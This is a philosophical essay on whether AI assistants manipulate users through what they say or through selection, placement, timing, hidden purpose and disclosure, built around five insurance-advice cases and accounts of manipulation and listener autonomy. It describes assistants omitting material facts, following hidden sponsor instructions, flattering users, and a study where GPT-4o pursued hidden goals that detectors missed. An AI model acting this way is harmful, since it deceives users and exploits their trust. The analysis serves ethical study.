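# Manipulation by Persuasive AI Assistants: Does the Wrong Lie in What They Say or in How They Direct Attention?

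## What content and channel mean for an AI assistant

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a computer program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people now use the leading AI systems every week. Many ask them questions they might once have taken to a doctor, a broker or a well-read friend. The answers can change what people believe and choose. Such influence is persuasion, whether or not the means are fair. Manipulation is influence that wrongs a person because of how it works on her, and philosophers disagree about what makes influence wrong in this way.

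The wrong in manipulation may lie in an answer's wording, which can be false, slanted or flattering. It may also lie in how the facts and products in the answer were chosen and ordered, and for whose benefit. Knowing how an answer is produced and who influences it helps to distinguish the two.

### How an answer comes about

The company that builds the model is the first to shape its behaviour. In pre-training, it trains a neural network on an immense quantity of text, from which the model picks up patterns of language and a broad range of information. Post-training then refines the model. In one common method, as Bengio and colleagues explain, people give feedback on the model's outputs and training rewards the kind they prefer. Companies also write down the behaviour they are training towards. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents, contrasts Anthropic's "constitution"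 of behavioural principles with OpenAI's much more detailed "model specification". The user can read these documents but has no say in the training. The documents also do not describe exactly how the model will behave, since OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not yet fully match the specification.

A trained model is one part of a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Often a company rents a model from another company and builds its own product on it, such as a customer-service chatbot. The company that puts the assistant in front of users is the deployer, whether or not it also trained the model.

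The deployer's main instrument is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts and that the user normally doesn't see. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) ranks the instructions a model may receive: OpenAI's own fixed rules, then its system messages, then the instructions of deployers (whom it calls "developers"), then the user's. When the deployer and the user want different things, the model follows the deployer, within OpenAI's rules. In one example, a deployer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the approved reply is "No", followed by an argument. OpenAI notes that the user may not know the deployer has turned off the model's usual neutrality, and adds that its usage policies forbid some forms of intentional deception.

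OpenAI defends this latitude on the grounds that deployers who impose overly restrictive rules will lose out in an open market. That seems right for restrictions customers notice, such as a recipe bot's refusal to discuss sport. The argument is weaker for a slant, because customers who cannot detect it have no reason to leave.

Memory is another input. The model works from the current conversation and, in some products, from the user's standing instructions and stored notes about her. She supplies the material, but the product's design determines which parts of it reach the model. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, the software shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know what was removed. A remark about last winter's flooded cellar can be lost this way without anyone intending it.

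Many assistants can also search the web or a database and write their answer from what they retrieve. The deployer or the model's maker decides which tools are available, the model usually decides when to use them, and outsiders write the pages that the search finds. The Model Spec gives such pages no authority to issue instructions, but a page can still shape the answer just by turning up in the search.

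The deployer's commercial arrangements underlie all of this. Hendrix (2024), in *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants*, interviewed two contributors to a long Google DeepMind paper that had listed favouring the developer at the user's expense among the ways an assistant can go wrong. OpenAI addresses this risk by forbidding the model to pursue revenue or upselling for OpenAI or any other provider of language models, a rule that no deployer or user can override. In OpenAI's example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the approved reply tells her that the free plan may serve her well. The rule still allows the assistant to promote the deployer's own sales. In another example, the fictional Acme store instructs its assistant not to bring up other shops and to steer customers who ask about them back to Acme's products, and OpenAI treats compliance as correct. Advertising,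 which OpenAI began to test in ChatGPT in early 2026, adds a third party with a financial interest.

### Content, and the five parts of the channel

Content covers the assistant's claims, arguments and tone, and whether the claims are true. Anyone who has the transcript and knows the subject can judge it. The channel is everything that determines which words reach the user, in what order, when, on whose behalf and with what disclosure.

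*Selection* is the choice of which facts, options or topics the user sees. Training, the system prompt, memory and retrieval all affect it. *Placement* is where an item appears, such as first in a list, with its description unchanged. *Timing* is when something comes up, including whether the user asked for it and what state she was in. *Purpose* is the goal that the deployer's instructions or the training gave the assistant for the conversation, whether or not the user knows of it. *Disclosure* is what the user learns about the other four. The most limited kind tells her only that she is talking to an AI. Intent disclosure also tells her what the assistant has been instructed to make her believe or do.

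Content and channel sometimes overlap. A notice that reads "this answer is sponsored" is made of words and can be false, like other content, but it counts as part of the channel because it describes the arrangement behind the answer. A system prompt can also dictate a warm tone, so a decision about the channel appears in the content. Content is best understood as what a conversation says and channel as what brought it about, and the same conversation can be at fault on both counts.

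Whether an assistant's selection of material is wrong depends on the considerations that guided it. Selection is not a fault in itself, because a three-hundred-word answer has to leave out nearly everything, and users don't expect an assistant to tell them everything.

### Five answers to one question

Suppose a user asks which of two home insurance policies to buy. Alder excludes flood damage, while Birch covers it but costs more. Floods are rare but possible where she lives, so sensible advisers could disagree about which policy suits her. Here are five things that might happen.

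- (a) The assistant tells her that Alder covers flood damage. This is false.
- (b) The assistant recommends Alder on price, speed of payment and customer ratings. Every statement is true, and the flood exclusion never comes up.
- (c) The assistant describes both policies fairly, exclusion included, and lists Alder first because Alder paid for the position.
- (d) The assistant recommends Alder, gives sound reasons and mentions the exclusion. An impartial adviser might have written the same text. But the system prompt, on Alder's behalf, told the assistant to recommend Alder, and the user does not know it.
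- (e) The user has not asked about insurance at all. She writes late at night that the storm outside frightens her, and the assistant brings up home insurance, accurately.

Case (a), the false statement, is a fault of content whether Alder paid for the falsehood or the model made a mistake, because in both cases she ends up with a false belief about her cover.

In (c), the paid first place, nothing in the descriptions needs correcting. If the placement influences her choice, it does so without giving her a reason. But if the list is headed "best first", or if users reasonably read any list from an adviser as a ranking, then the order amounts to a claim that may be false, which makes this a matter of content. How far (c) is purely a channel case therefore depends on what people take the order of a list to mean.

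Case (d), the hidden instruction, isolates purpose and disclosure because the text itself is unobjectionable. Had Birch been the sponsor, the user would have read an equally presentable case for Birch. The reasons she read are good, but they don't explain why the assistant recommended what it did. The rival accounts of manipulation disagree about whether this wrongs her, given that she could have had the same advice from an honest broker. OpenAI is testing a format that resembles a disclosed version of this case, in which a person clicks an ad in ChatGPT and starts a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors (Schwartz 2026, *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*). That agent may have much the same purpose as the assistant in (d), but the user has clicked an ad to reach it.

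In (e), the storm case, something also selected insurance as the topic. The timing makes it uncomfortable, since few people would mind the same paragraph on a calm afternoon. But a friend might also be right to mention insurance during a storm, so the timing alone doesn't settle whether (e) abuses her fear or gives her a useful prompt.

### The omission that sits on the line

The remaining case, (b), is the answer that omits the flood exclusion, and it does not belong to content or channel alone. It can be seen as a misleading text, because a user who believes every sentence will think that Alder has no serious drawback. It can also be seen as an act of selection, because the process that produced it left out a relevant fact.

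OpenAI's Model Spec addresses omission under two rules. Under "Do not lie", OpenAI tells its models not to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, and calls this "lying by omission". Under "Don't have an agenda", it lists "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" among the ways of steering a user. The first rule depends on how much the missing information matters to the user's understanding, while the second depends on whether leaving it out serves some end of the assistant's own.

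The same misleading text can also have different origins. The model may have had the full policy document and left out the exclusion. The deployer may have told it not to mention exclusions. Or the search may have returned only Alder's marketing page, which did not mention the exclusion. A reader of the transcript could not tell which of these had happened. An experiment in which an assistant withholds facts is therefore relevant to both the content view and the channel view, and its result does not favor either one without further argument.

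Something similar is true of the other cases. One transcript and the policy document are enough to expose (a), but no single transcript is enough to expose a paid position or a hidden instruction. To find those, someone has to see the system prompt or the contract, compare many conversations, or run an experiment that randomly varies one thing. The experiment could swap the order of the options but keep their descriptions, or keep the text but tell a random half of the users about the sponsor. Researchers usually report the results in percentage points or standard deviations. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages, so if 40% of users choose Alder when it comes second and 52% when it comes first, the effect is 12 percentage points. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, so an effect of 0.2 standard deviations means the average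 score moved by a fifth of that spread.

### Why the location matters

The remedy depends on where we locate the fault. If it lies in content, the natural remedy is an accuracy rule under which the assistant may not misstate the cover and perhaps must mention major exclusions. An inspector can enforce such a rule by reading answers, without knowing who paid whom. The rule addresses (a) and, if it also requires completeness, (b). It does nothing about (c), (d) or (e), which contain no inaccuracy.

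Channel faults call for three other tools, and OpenAI's advertising test uses disclosure, separation of interests and user control. For disclosure, Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users* describes ads that appear below the answer under a "sponsored" label. Separation of interests means keeping the party who pays away from the process that writes the advice, and OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that ads do not influence the answers. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, made a similar distinction. According to Search Engine Journal, he called pay-to-rank advertising, which is case (c), "catastrophic" but was willing to consider placement that does not affect recommendations. For user control, people can dismiss an ad, turn off personalisation, or give up some of their free messages in return for no ads.

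For (e) the obvious remedy is to limit when commercial material may appear. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026), though otherwise hostile, notes that when OpenAI announced its ad test, it said ads would stay away from "sensitive or regulated" topics. Such limits can change, and *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August the company was allowing some health and finance ads and had changed its rules four times since March. These limits are also part of OpenAI's own description of its system, and users have little means of checking its most important claim, that the answers are independent of the ads.

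A remedy that addresses the wrong problem can leave the real one uncorrected. Labelling (a) as sponsored gives the user a reason to be suspicious, but it does not tell her that she has no flood cover. Making (d) perfectly accurate would still leave her unaware of the sponsor.

Still, a view about where the wrong lies doesn't settle which rules to adopt. Someone might hold that the hidden purpose in (d) is the real wrong and yet favour accuracy rules, because regulators can read an assistant's answers but can seldom discover the purpose behind them. Someone else might think that only false beliefs do harm and still want sponsors kept away from the answers, because many falsehoods would come from sponsors. Both would need to explain what, if anything, the user in (d) has lost.

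## Philosophical accounts of manipulation

Whether anyone manipulated the user in case (d), who never learned of Alder's instruction, depends on what manipulation is. It might be influence that bypasses reason, or pressure, or trickery, or hidden influence, or influence by someone who does not care whether the other person sees the reasons relevant to her choice.

Robert Noggle, who defends the view that manipulation is a form of trickery, surveys the field in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised in March 2026). He separates the question of which influences count as manipulation from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. Defining manipulation as "wrongful influence" would make it wrong by definition without helping to identify which influences are manipulative. Most philosophers therefore look for a feature, such as deception,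 that can be identified before judging whether the influence is wrong, and then argue that this feature explains the wrong.

### Bypassing reason, and pressure

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a well-known statement of the first idea, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". This is appealing because rational persuasion gives someone reasons to weigh, so manipulation presumably works in some other way. A subliminal "Drink Coke" message would be a clear case if it really made people go and buy Coke without thinking.

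Accounts that define manipulation as influence that bypasses reasoning have trouble specifying how much reasoning it must bypass. If it must bypass all of it, guilt trips are not manipulation, because the victim may think hard about what she is doing. If it is enough that something other than a reason moved her, then graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking manipulate smokers, and a man who dresses up for a job interview manipulates his interviewer. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds that people often accept testimony from a credible source without deliberating, which alone hardly makes the source a manipulator. This applies directly to assistants, because a user who asks which policy to buy is asking for something very like testimony.

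Some recent writers drop the claim that manipulation bypasses reasoning but still hold that it damages reasoning. On Massimo Renzo's version, the manipulator uses a person's reasoning to get her to respond badly to her reasons, which includes doing the right thing for the wrong reason. This fits lies better than the bypassing view does, since a liar needs a victim who draws conclusions. But "reasons" can mean those she would recognise, those the facts give her or those morality gives her, and the definition is hard to test until someone specifies which.

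Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King based their account on pressure instead, placing manipulation between persuasion and coercion. In their example, a doctor lets a patient see that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it, intimidated but unconvinced. Nagging and emotional blackmail work in much the same way. The best argument for this definition is that the others have difficulty accounting for such tactics. Its weakness is that it leaves out manipulation without pressure. In Shakespeare's play, Iago destroys Othello without pressuring him, by giving him false evidence that his wife is unfaithful. Most writers on manipulative pressure accept this and claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate. An assistant could use pressure, for instance by threatening to end the conversation, but in the five insurance answers, the user faces no unpleasant consequence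 for saying no.

### Trickery

Noggle (1996) begins *Manipulative Actions* by observing that manipulators often lead people astray without lying. He compares belief, desire and emotion to levers, each with an ideal setting. A person's beliefs should be true, and she should attend to a belief if and only if it is true and relevant to her situation. Her desires should match what she thinks she has most reason to do. Her emotions should fit the facts and draw her attention to whatever is most important. In his account, to manipulate someone is to try to move one of these levers away from its ideal setting.

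The condition about attention matters most for the insurance cases. Noggle counts drawing someone's attention to a red herring as manipulation, even if the red herring is true. He also counts intentional omission, because people should attend to everything relevant. His example is a charity that collects for a good cause and doesn't mention how much of the money pays for overheads and large salaries. This is very close to case (b), where the answer omits the flood exclusion. So under a theory about faulty states of mind, an answer can be manipulative even if every sentence in it is true.

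These ideals are the influencer's own, which is why Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls the theory "influencer-centered". On this view, a salesman who honestly thinks flood cover is irrelevant to a customer does not trick her by not mentioning it, though he may still give her bad advice.

*Interpersonal Manipulation*, by Klenk, gives the hardest counterexample for case (d). A politician who doesn't care about the environment at all notices that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins the election. The voters have accepted sound arguments for a true conclusion, so no lever seems to have moved the wrong way, yet Klenk thinks she manipulated them. A defender of the trickery theory might say that the voters broke a rule against acting on insincere influence. Klenk replies that this comes close to a vicious circle, because manipulation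 would then mean trying to make someone break a rule against being manipulated.

A simpler defence is that the voters presumably also believe that the politician cares, and a belief about someone's sincerity can be false in the ordinary way. If she wants them to hold that false belief, she has tricked them after all. Radim Bělohrad goes further in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* and argues that manipulation always involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* disputes this with many cases that seem to involve no such concealment. A teenager who nags for a new phone, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hides nothing. But such cases show only that someone can manipulate without concealing her intentions, not that concealment is innocent when it does occur, so they leave (d) open.

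In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle extends the theory to cover pressure. He argues that all ordinary manipulation works by inducing mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty state of mind, and pressure produces an akratic choice, one that goes against the person's own judgment of what is best. The claim about pressure looks doubtful. In one of Klenk's examples, a husband threatens to hurt himself unless his wife eats the food he has cooked. She may well judge, perhaps correctly, that eating it is best, in which case she has made no mistake even though he has plainly manipulated her.

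### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that a person isn't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. The definition explains well why manipulation undermines reason, because people cannot scrutinise what they do not notice. It also seems well suited to software, whose users see very little of how it works.

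Yet people often see what a manipulator is doing. A buyer at a house viewing may know why the estate agent made the place smell of fresh cookies. Customers trying to cancel a subscription may know that the company made the process tedious so that they would give up. Klenk counts both as manipulation. He also asks whether it is the intended result, the psychological mechanism, or the way the message came about that has to stay hidden. The answer determines whether the user in case (d) was manipulated. She can see each of the reasons that moved her but not the instruction, so she was manipulated if hiding the instruction is enough. If only a hidden mechanism counts, she heard an ordinary argument.

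Klenk also objects on moral grounds to defining manipulation as hidden. Under that definition, exposing manipulation ends it, so the burden moves from the manipulator to the victim, who has to learn to spot it. A deployer would no longer be manipulating users once it mentioned Alder's instruction in a line that most of them skip. Anyone who wants to rely on disclosure as a remedy has to decide whether such a line would be enough.

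### Indifference to revealing reasons

Klenk defines a manipulator as someone who aims to affect another person, and whose choice of means is not explained by an aim to reveal reasons to that person. For example, a fraudster who writes to a parent posing as their child in distress need not want to create false beliefs for their own sake. He uses whatever works, and would use the truth if it worked better.

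The account's main attraction is that one idea covers cases that otherwise look unrelated, including lies, nagging, the smell of cookies and the insincere politician. It also covers a school cafeteria manager who puts the healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. Klenk argues that the trickery theory has trouble with this case because the manager wants pupils to eat salad but isn't trying to get them to make a mistake. Whether the manager is manipulative is open to dispute, so the example will persuade only some readers.

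The definition concerns the choice of means, so (d) is less simple than it looks. The instruction "Recommend Alder" fixes the goal but not how the assistant should argue for it. If the assistant gives sound reasons and mentions the exclusion because candid answers sell best, it resembles the politician. If the deployer instead built it to explain the drawbacks of every policy even when this loses the sale, the aim of revealing reasons explains how it argues, but not what it argues for. A barrister is in a similar position, and nobody thinks she manipulates the court because her client chose the conclusion, although the court knows whom she represents.

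Klenk uses the job interview to show that other definitions are too broad, but a candidate who picks a suit because it will impress seems to meet his criterion too. He could answer that the suit gives the employer a reason, for instance by showing that the candidate takes the job seriously. This answer would help only if the candidate wore the suit to give that reason.

### Verdicts on the five insurance answers

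The table applies the accounts to the five cases, assuming that the deployer arranged each answer to sell Alder and that the user does not know this. "Bypassing" is used in the strict sense of influence that works without the user's deliberation.

| Account | (a) False statement | (b) Omitted exclusion | (c) Paid first place | (d) Hidden instruction | (e) Storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing | No: she reasons from a false premise | No: she reasons from partial facts | Yes, if the position moves her without her thinking about it | No | Only if fear decides for her |
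| Pressure | No | No | No | No | No, unless the assistant keeps pushing |
| Trickery | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the aim is to give Alder more attention than it merits | Only if the deployer wants her to think the advice impartial | Only if the aim is to make her overrate the risk |
| Hidden influence | Yes, unless she could easily check | Yes, unless she could easily check | Yes, if she is unaware of its effect | Yes, if a hidden purpose is enough | Yes, if she cannot tell why the topic came up |
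| Indifference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the assistant would be candid at the cost of a sale | Yes, if the timing is there because fear sells |

One could defend case (c) by saying that something has to come first in a list. Defenders of nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything, make the same argument about cafeteria displays and about doctors who must mention either the survival rate or the death rate first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a passenger on a crowded subway car, who will inevitably bump into other people but is not entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. By the same reasoning, Alder's place at the top might be blameless if it resulted from chance or alphabetical order, yet open to objection if Alder paid for it.

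In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that she may lose her job so that she will be too anxious to resist him. Her job is irrelevant to that decision, whereas the storm in (e) is relevant to home insurance. On the trickery account, the assistant may therefore mention insurance to a frightened user, but it may not use her fear to make floods seem more likely than they are.

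Answers (b), (c) and (d) contain no false sentences, but all three can count as manipulation on each of the trickery, hidden-influence and indifference accounts, depending on how the answers were produced. Even in (b), where an informed reader can see that the exclusion is missing, the trickery account also requires that someone omitted it on purpose. Klenk gives the example of the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which could be part of a guilt trip or a harmless reminder. He concludes that a program that classifies texts could not reliably identify manipulation from the words alone.

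This is more awkward for the content view than for the channel view, but it doesn't refute the content view. Someone who thinks the wrong lies in misleading people can rely on the trickery account for (a) and (b), and can say that the user in (d) has no complaint because her beliefs are true and her reasons are good. On the channel view, the user in (d) must have a complaint. Only the hidden influence account (if the hidden thing may be a purpose) and the indifference account (if candour served the sale) give her one without assuming anything about what the deployer wanted her to believe.

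### Manipulation without intention

In the version of (b) where the search returned only Alder's marketing page, nobody arranged the answers or tried to hide the exclusion from the user. Under Noggle's 1996 definition, manipulation is an attempt, so nobody manipulated her.

That verdict seems right for a stray search result, but less so for software that shows visitors different designs of a web page and automatically keeps the one that sells most. The owner asked only for sales, but the winning design may well mislead people or wear them down. Klenk argues that the trickery account misses such cases, and that more of them will come from systems whose behaviour nobody chose in detail. Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, could arise this way. If people tend to prefer answers that flatter them, training on their preferences will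 reward flattery even though nobody asked for it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several responses. One is to insist that manipulation requires intent and find another name for what the software does. Another is to drop the requirement of any state of mind. Intermediate proposals are to call the influence "manipulation-like" or to hold the designer responsible for taking too little care. The last proposal has some support from cases involving only humans. Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate others through recklessness, by wanting a result and not minding how she gets it. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents are an attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, although she does not consciously intend this.

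Klenk solves this by replacing intentions with functions. The function of a video site's "watch next video" suggestion may be to keep people watching. If its function is not to show them reasons for watching, it is manipulative, whatever anyone intended. In (e), the function of mentioning insurance during storms depends on why the habit persisted, which only someone who knew the system's history could tell. The habit is manipulative if it persisted because it sold policies, but probably not if it persisted because users later found it helpful.

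*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, also defines manipulation without requiring intent. It counts a system's communication as manipulative if the human registers something from it and responds in a way that benefits the system, for at least one of three reasons: her rational deliberation was bypassed, she adopted a faulty state of mind, or the system pressured her by attaching a penalty to refusal. A response benefits the system if it serves the objective on which the designers trained it. This condition replaces the intention required by other theories, because it separates systematic manipulation from chance error. A model that states at random that Alder covers floods has made an error, but it has manipulated users if its training rewarded sales and it learned to say so because users then buy.

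The definition works well for sycophancy, where training rewards the user's approval, but less well for a sponsored assistant. In (d) the sale benefits Alder, and the model's training objective may not have mentioned Alder. Even if training rewarded the model for obeying deployers, the benefit would come from obeying, whereas the definition requires it to come from the user's response. The gap is understandable because Kenton and colleagues were writing about accidental design mistakes and set deliberate misuse aside.

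They also admit that their account may be too broad, since it includes jokes that work by briefly planting a false belief, stories with a surprising twist, and the graphic pictures of smoking. They accept this because, for safety, they would rather know about every such case than miss some. This policy is sensible for a warning system but would be a poor basis for assigning blame.

### Whether indifference covers too much

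Klenk himself raises a similar problem for the indifference account. A language model produces likely continuations of text. If that is its function, then its function is not to reveal reasons, and every answer it gives might be manipulative, even a correct bread recipe. He grants that this result would be no help, because there is plausibly a line between legitimate and illegitimate uses of these systems, and the account would blur it.

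Klenk's definition partly answers this, since it covers only influence aimed at some effect on a person, and predicting text has no such aim. But this excludes fewer systems than it may seem to. Klenk wrote that applications like ChatGPT could not yet tune their output towards goals other than predicting text, although his paper also describes training on human rankings of a model's answers. Developers now routinely train assistants this way, and a deployer can add a sales goal in the system prompt.

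Klenk also sketches a test, which compares what the system told a user with what it would have told her if its aim had been to reveal reasons to her. A discrepancy could be a sign of indifference. The bread recipe passes and (b) fails, as they should. Case (d) also passes, because an impartial adviser might have written the same words, even though it closely resembles the case of the politician whom Klenk calls a manipulator. The discrepancy would show over many conversations, because the assistant would also tell users better suited to Birch to buy Alder. So the test can expose a biased assistant, but it cannot settle whether the assistant manipulated a user who would have received the same advice anyway. Klenk does not claim to have solved this problem, and says that the account's key terms still need clarification.

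### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

Influence can harm someone through its outcome, as when her cellar floods and she has no cover, or through its process, by damaging the way she decides, whatever the outcome. Suppose there is no flood and the user in (b) saves money every year by having bought Alder. If only outcomes counted, the omission would have benefited her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hardly anyone defends the view that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. The encyclopedia describes a man who uses a manipulative tactic to stop a friend from going back to an abusive partner. He was probably justified, but an honest way of helping her would have been better, so something still counts against what he did.

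The usual explanation of why manipulation is wrong is that it interferes with a person's autonomy. Sarah Buss disputes this, arguing that a manipulated person still makes her own choice and that autonomous people wouldn't refuse all manipulation, since courtship involves a lot of it. One reply is that false beliefs make people worse at reaching the goals they have chosen. That explains what is wrong with (a) and (b), but not (d), where the user's beliefs about both policies are true. Renzo comes closer to explaining (d), because he holds that the manipulator uses a person's own reasoning for the manipulator's ends. But he also requires that the person respond inadequately to her reasons, and the user in (d) may respond adequately.

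Sophie Gibert argues, more radically, that manipulation is never wrong in itself and is wrong only when it infringes some other right. If she is correct, the complaint in (d) would have to rest on something like a right to know whom one's adviser works for. Whether listeners have such a right is a question for theories of listener autonomy, such as those of T. M. Scanlon and David Strauss.

A user can also be harmed without being manipulated. If a model mistakenly states that Alder covers floods, it has not manipulated the user on most of these accounts, but the user is as badly off as if it had. Legislators who ban manipulative techniques, as the EU has, must define those techniques and decide whether the ban applies only when harm results.

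Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found the same gap when they tried to measure manipulation. They had 1,035 people discuss everyday questions with an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which in some conditions pursued a hidden goal that was harmful or benign. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four existing automated methods for assessing manipulation or persuasion in text failed to track how far these beliefs moved. This result doesn't show that manipulative wording has no effect, because the methods may be poor. The size of a change in belief doesn't measure manipulation either, because honest advice can change someone's mind completely, and the user in (d) may have been about to buy Alder anyway.

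## Theories of listener autonomy and whether they fit assistants

The user in case (d) believes nothing false about either policy and has good reasons for buying Alder. If the hidden instruction wrongs her anyway, one explanation is that it fails to respect her listener autonomy, her standing to decide for herself what to believe and how to weigh the reasons others offer her. The best-developed theories of listener autonomy come from the philosophy of free speech. Philosophers developed them mainly to determine when a government may silence a speaker, and assumed that the speaker was a person, so their arguments need some adjustment before they apply to an assistant.

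### Scanlon's autonomous listener

T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known version of the argument in *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972). It starts from the fact that speech can do serious harm, for example by misleading readers about a medicine or convincing someone to burn down a shop. Governments are normally allowed to prevent serious harm, so anyone who wants them to tolerate such speech has to say why.

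Scanlon began by proposing that a government has only the powers that citizens could accept while still regarding themselves as equal, autonomous and rational. An autonomous person, in his sense, is the final judge of what she believes and does. She can rely on other people's judgment, but she needs her own reasons for thinking it likely to be right, and she has to weigh it against any contrary evidence.

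Suppose the government asks a citizen for the power to ban speech that would give her false beliefs. To accept, she would have to let officials decide which beliefs are false, and the ban would remove the arguments she needed to check their decision. Or suppose the government wants to ban speech that would convince people to commit crimes. Someone who hears such a speech and burns down a shop has judged for himself that the act was worthwhile. Scanlon held that this judgment makes the act the arsonist's own, so the government may punish the arson but can't use it as a reason to ban the speech.

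Scanlon called the result the Millian principle, after John Stuart Mill. As he later summarised it in *Comment on Shiffrin's Thinker-Based Approach to Freedom of Speech* (2011), no justification for restricting speech can count the harm people suffer by forming false beliefs, or the harm that follows when speech leads people to think they have reason to do something damaging.

The principle concerns justifications, so a town may still ban loudspeakers at night because of the noise. The principle also leaves many uses of speech unprotected. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Scanlon's distinction protects speech that illuminates a person's reasons, for example by persuading her, but not speech that changes them, such as a threat, an order, a reward or an offer of new means. In Scanlon's example, a government may stop an inventor from handing out a simple recipe for nerve gas,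 because the recipe gives people the means to make a weapon.

The principle has an awkward implication for case (a), in which the assistant falsely says that Alder covers floods. The harm to the user is the false belief itself, so under the principle a legislator could not cite that harm to justify a law against such statements. Scanlon came to see this as a serious defect, since it would undermine good reasons for banning false advertising.

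### Strauss on persuasion and lies

The legal scholar David Strauss offered a principle that handles false advertising better: the government may not restrict speech for fear that it will persuade people to do harmful, hateful or illegal things (as summarized in the Harvard Political Review's *The Persuasion Principle in Campus Speech*). In *Persuasion, Autonomy, and Freedom of Expression* (1991), Strauss used "persuasion" only for influence that works by offering people reasons, which is narrower than the word's neutral sense.

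Strauss defends the principle by comparing censorship to lying. A liar gets his victim to pursue his aims instead of her own by controlling what she believes. A government that suppresses a convincing pamphlet so that nobody acts on it does something similar, since it gets citizens to behave as it wants by controlling what they can consider. By the same reasoning, the principle doesn't protect manipulation, because lies and speech designed to make people act before they can think don't persuade in Strauss's sense. He also allows exceptions when following the principle would have sufficiently severe consequences.

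The exception covers (a), and it plausibly covers (b) if someone left out the flood exclusion to make the sale. The comparison with lying also matters for assistants because a censor need not say anything false. If censorship wrongs people, it does so by selecting what they get to consider. A deployer that has its assistant leave out the exclusion does the same thing on a small, private scale.

The censor uses force and takes the pamphlet away from everyone, while the user in (b) can still read the policy. Strauss's principle also covers only wrongs done by governments, a limitation he acknowledged and described as a libertarian bias. But anyone who accepts his explanation of what is wrong with censorship already accepts that controlling which information reaches a listener can violate the listener's autonomy, whoever does it.

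Case (d) is harder for him because his account does not clearly settle which of two facts should decide it. The assistant gives the user sound reasons, which is persuasion in his sense, but it also directs her towards Alder's goal without her knowing.

### Several things called autonomy

Susan Brison argued in *The Autonomy Defense of Free Speech* (1998) that writers on free speech use "autonomy" in several senses, and that none of them supports a right to free speech strong enough to protect hate speech. An argument can look sound only because it switches between these senses.

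Scanlon has made much the same complaint, partly against himself. In a passage he calls a rant in *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?* (2011), he asks people to stop talking about autonomy altogether. He observes that the word sometimes means a capacity that free speech improves by putting people in a better position to decide, and sometimes a liberty that others should not interfere with. His own early argument used it to mean listeners' responsibility for what they come to believe.

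Whether the assistant violated the user's autonomy in case (b) depends on which of these senses is meant. Nobody interfered with her liberty, since she could have bought either policy or neither. She may also be responsible for her choice, if a careful buyer would have read the document. But she was in a worse position to decide than she would have been after an honest answer.

Another common definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, describes autonomy as living by reasons and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulative or distorting forces. This may well be correct, but using it to explain why manipulation is wrong would be circular, because we have to know what counts as manipulation before we can tell who is autonomous.

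Scanlon revised his theory in *Freedom of Expression and Categories of Expression* (1979). He listed the interests that free speech serves instead of deriving everything from one idea of autonomy. Speakers want access to an audience. Audiences want a good environment for forming their beliefs and desires. Bystanders want to avoid the side effects of speech and to live in a society where speech goes well. Whether a restriction is justified depends on which of these interests are at stake and on what the government would be likely to do with the power.

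This explains why political speech and advertising call for different rules. People need to make up their own minds about politics, and a government that could ban false political opinions would threaten their ability to do so. A ban on false advertising probably doesn't threaten anyone's ability to decide what to buy and may improve it. Scanlon admits this approach is messier than applying one principle, because it requires value judgments and evidence about how regulators behave. Godfrey-Smith (2026) still uses the 1972 paper in an argument for broad tolerance of expression, while noting that Scanlon has mostly disowned it.

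The idea of a good environment suits assistants well. Omissions, paid positions and badly timed suggestions can make an environment worse without adding a false sentence. But the idea helps less in deciding whether anyone has wronged the user. A town with a poor library is also a bad environment for forming beliefs, yet its readers may have no complaint against anyone. In case (b), the environment is equally poor whether the deployer suppressed the exclusion or the search happened to miss it.

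### Shiffrin's thinker

In *A Thinker-Based Approach to Freedom of Speech*, Seana Shiffrin (2011) argues that a theory of free speech should start from the thinker, who speaks and listens because thinking requires both, rather than from the speaker or the listener. She lists interests that every thinker has, including believing true things about themselves and their surroundings, using their imagination, developing their own personality, and living among others who can do the same.

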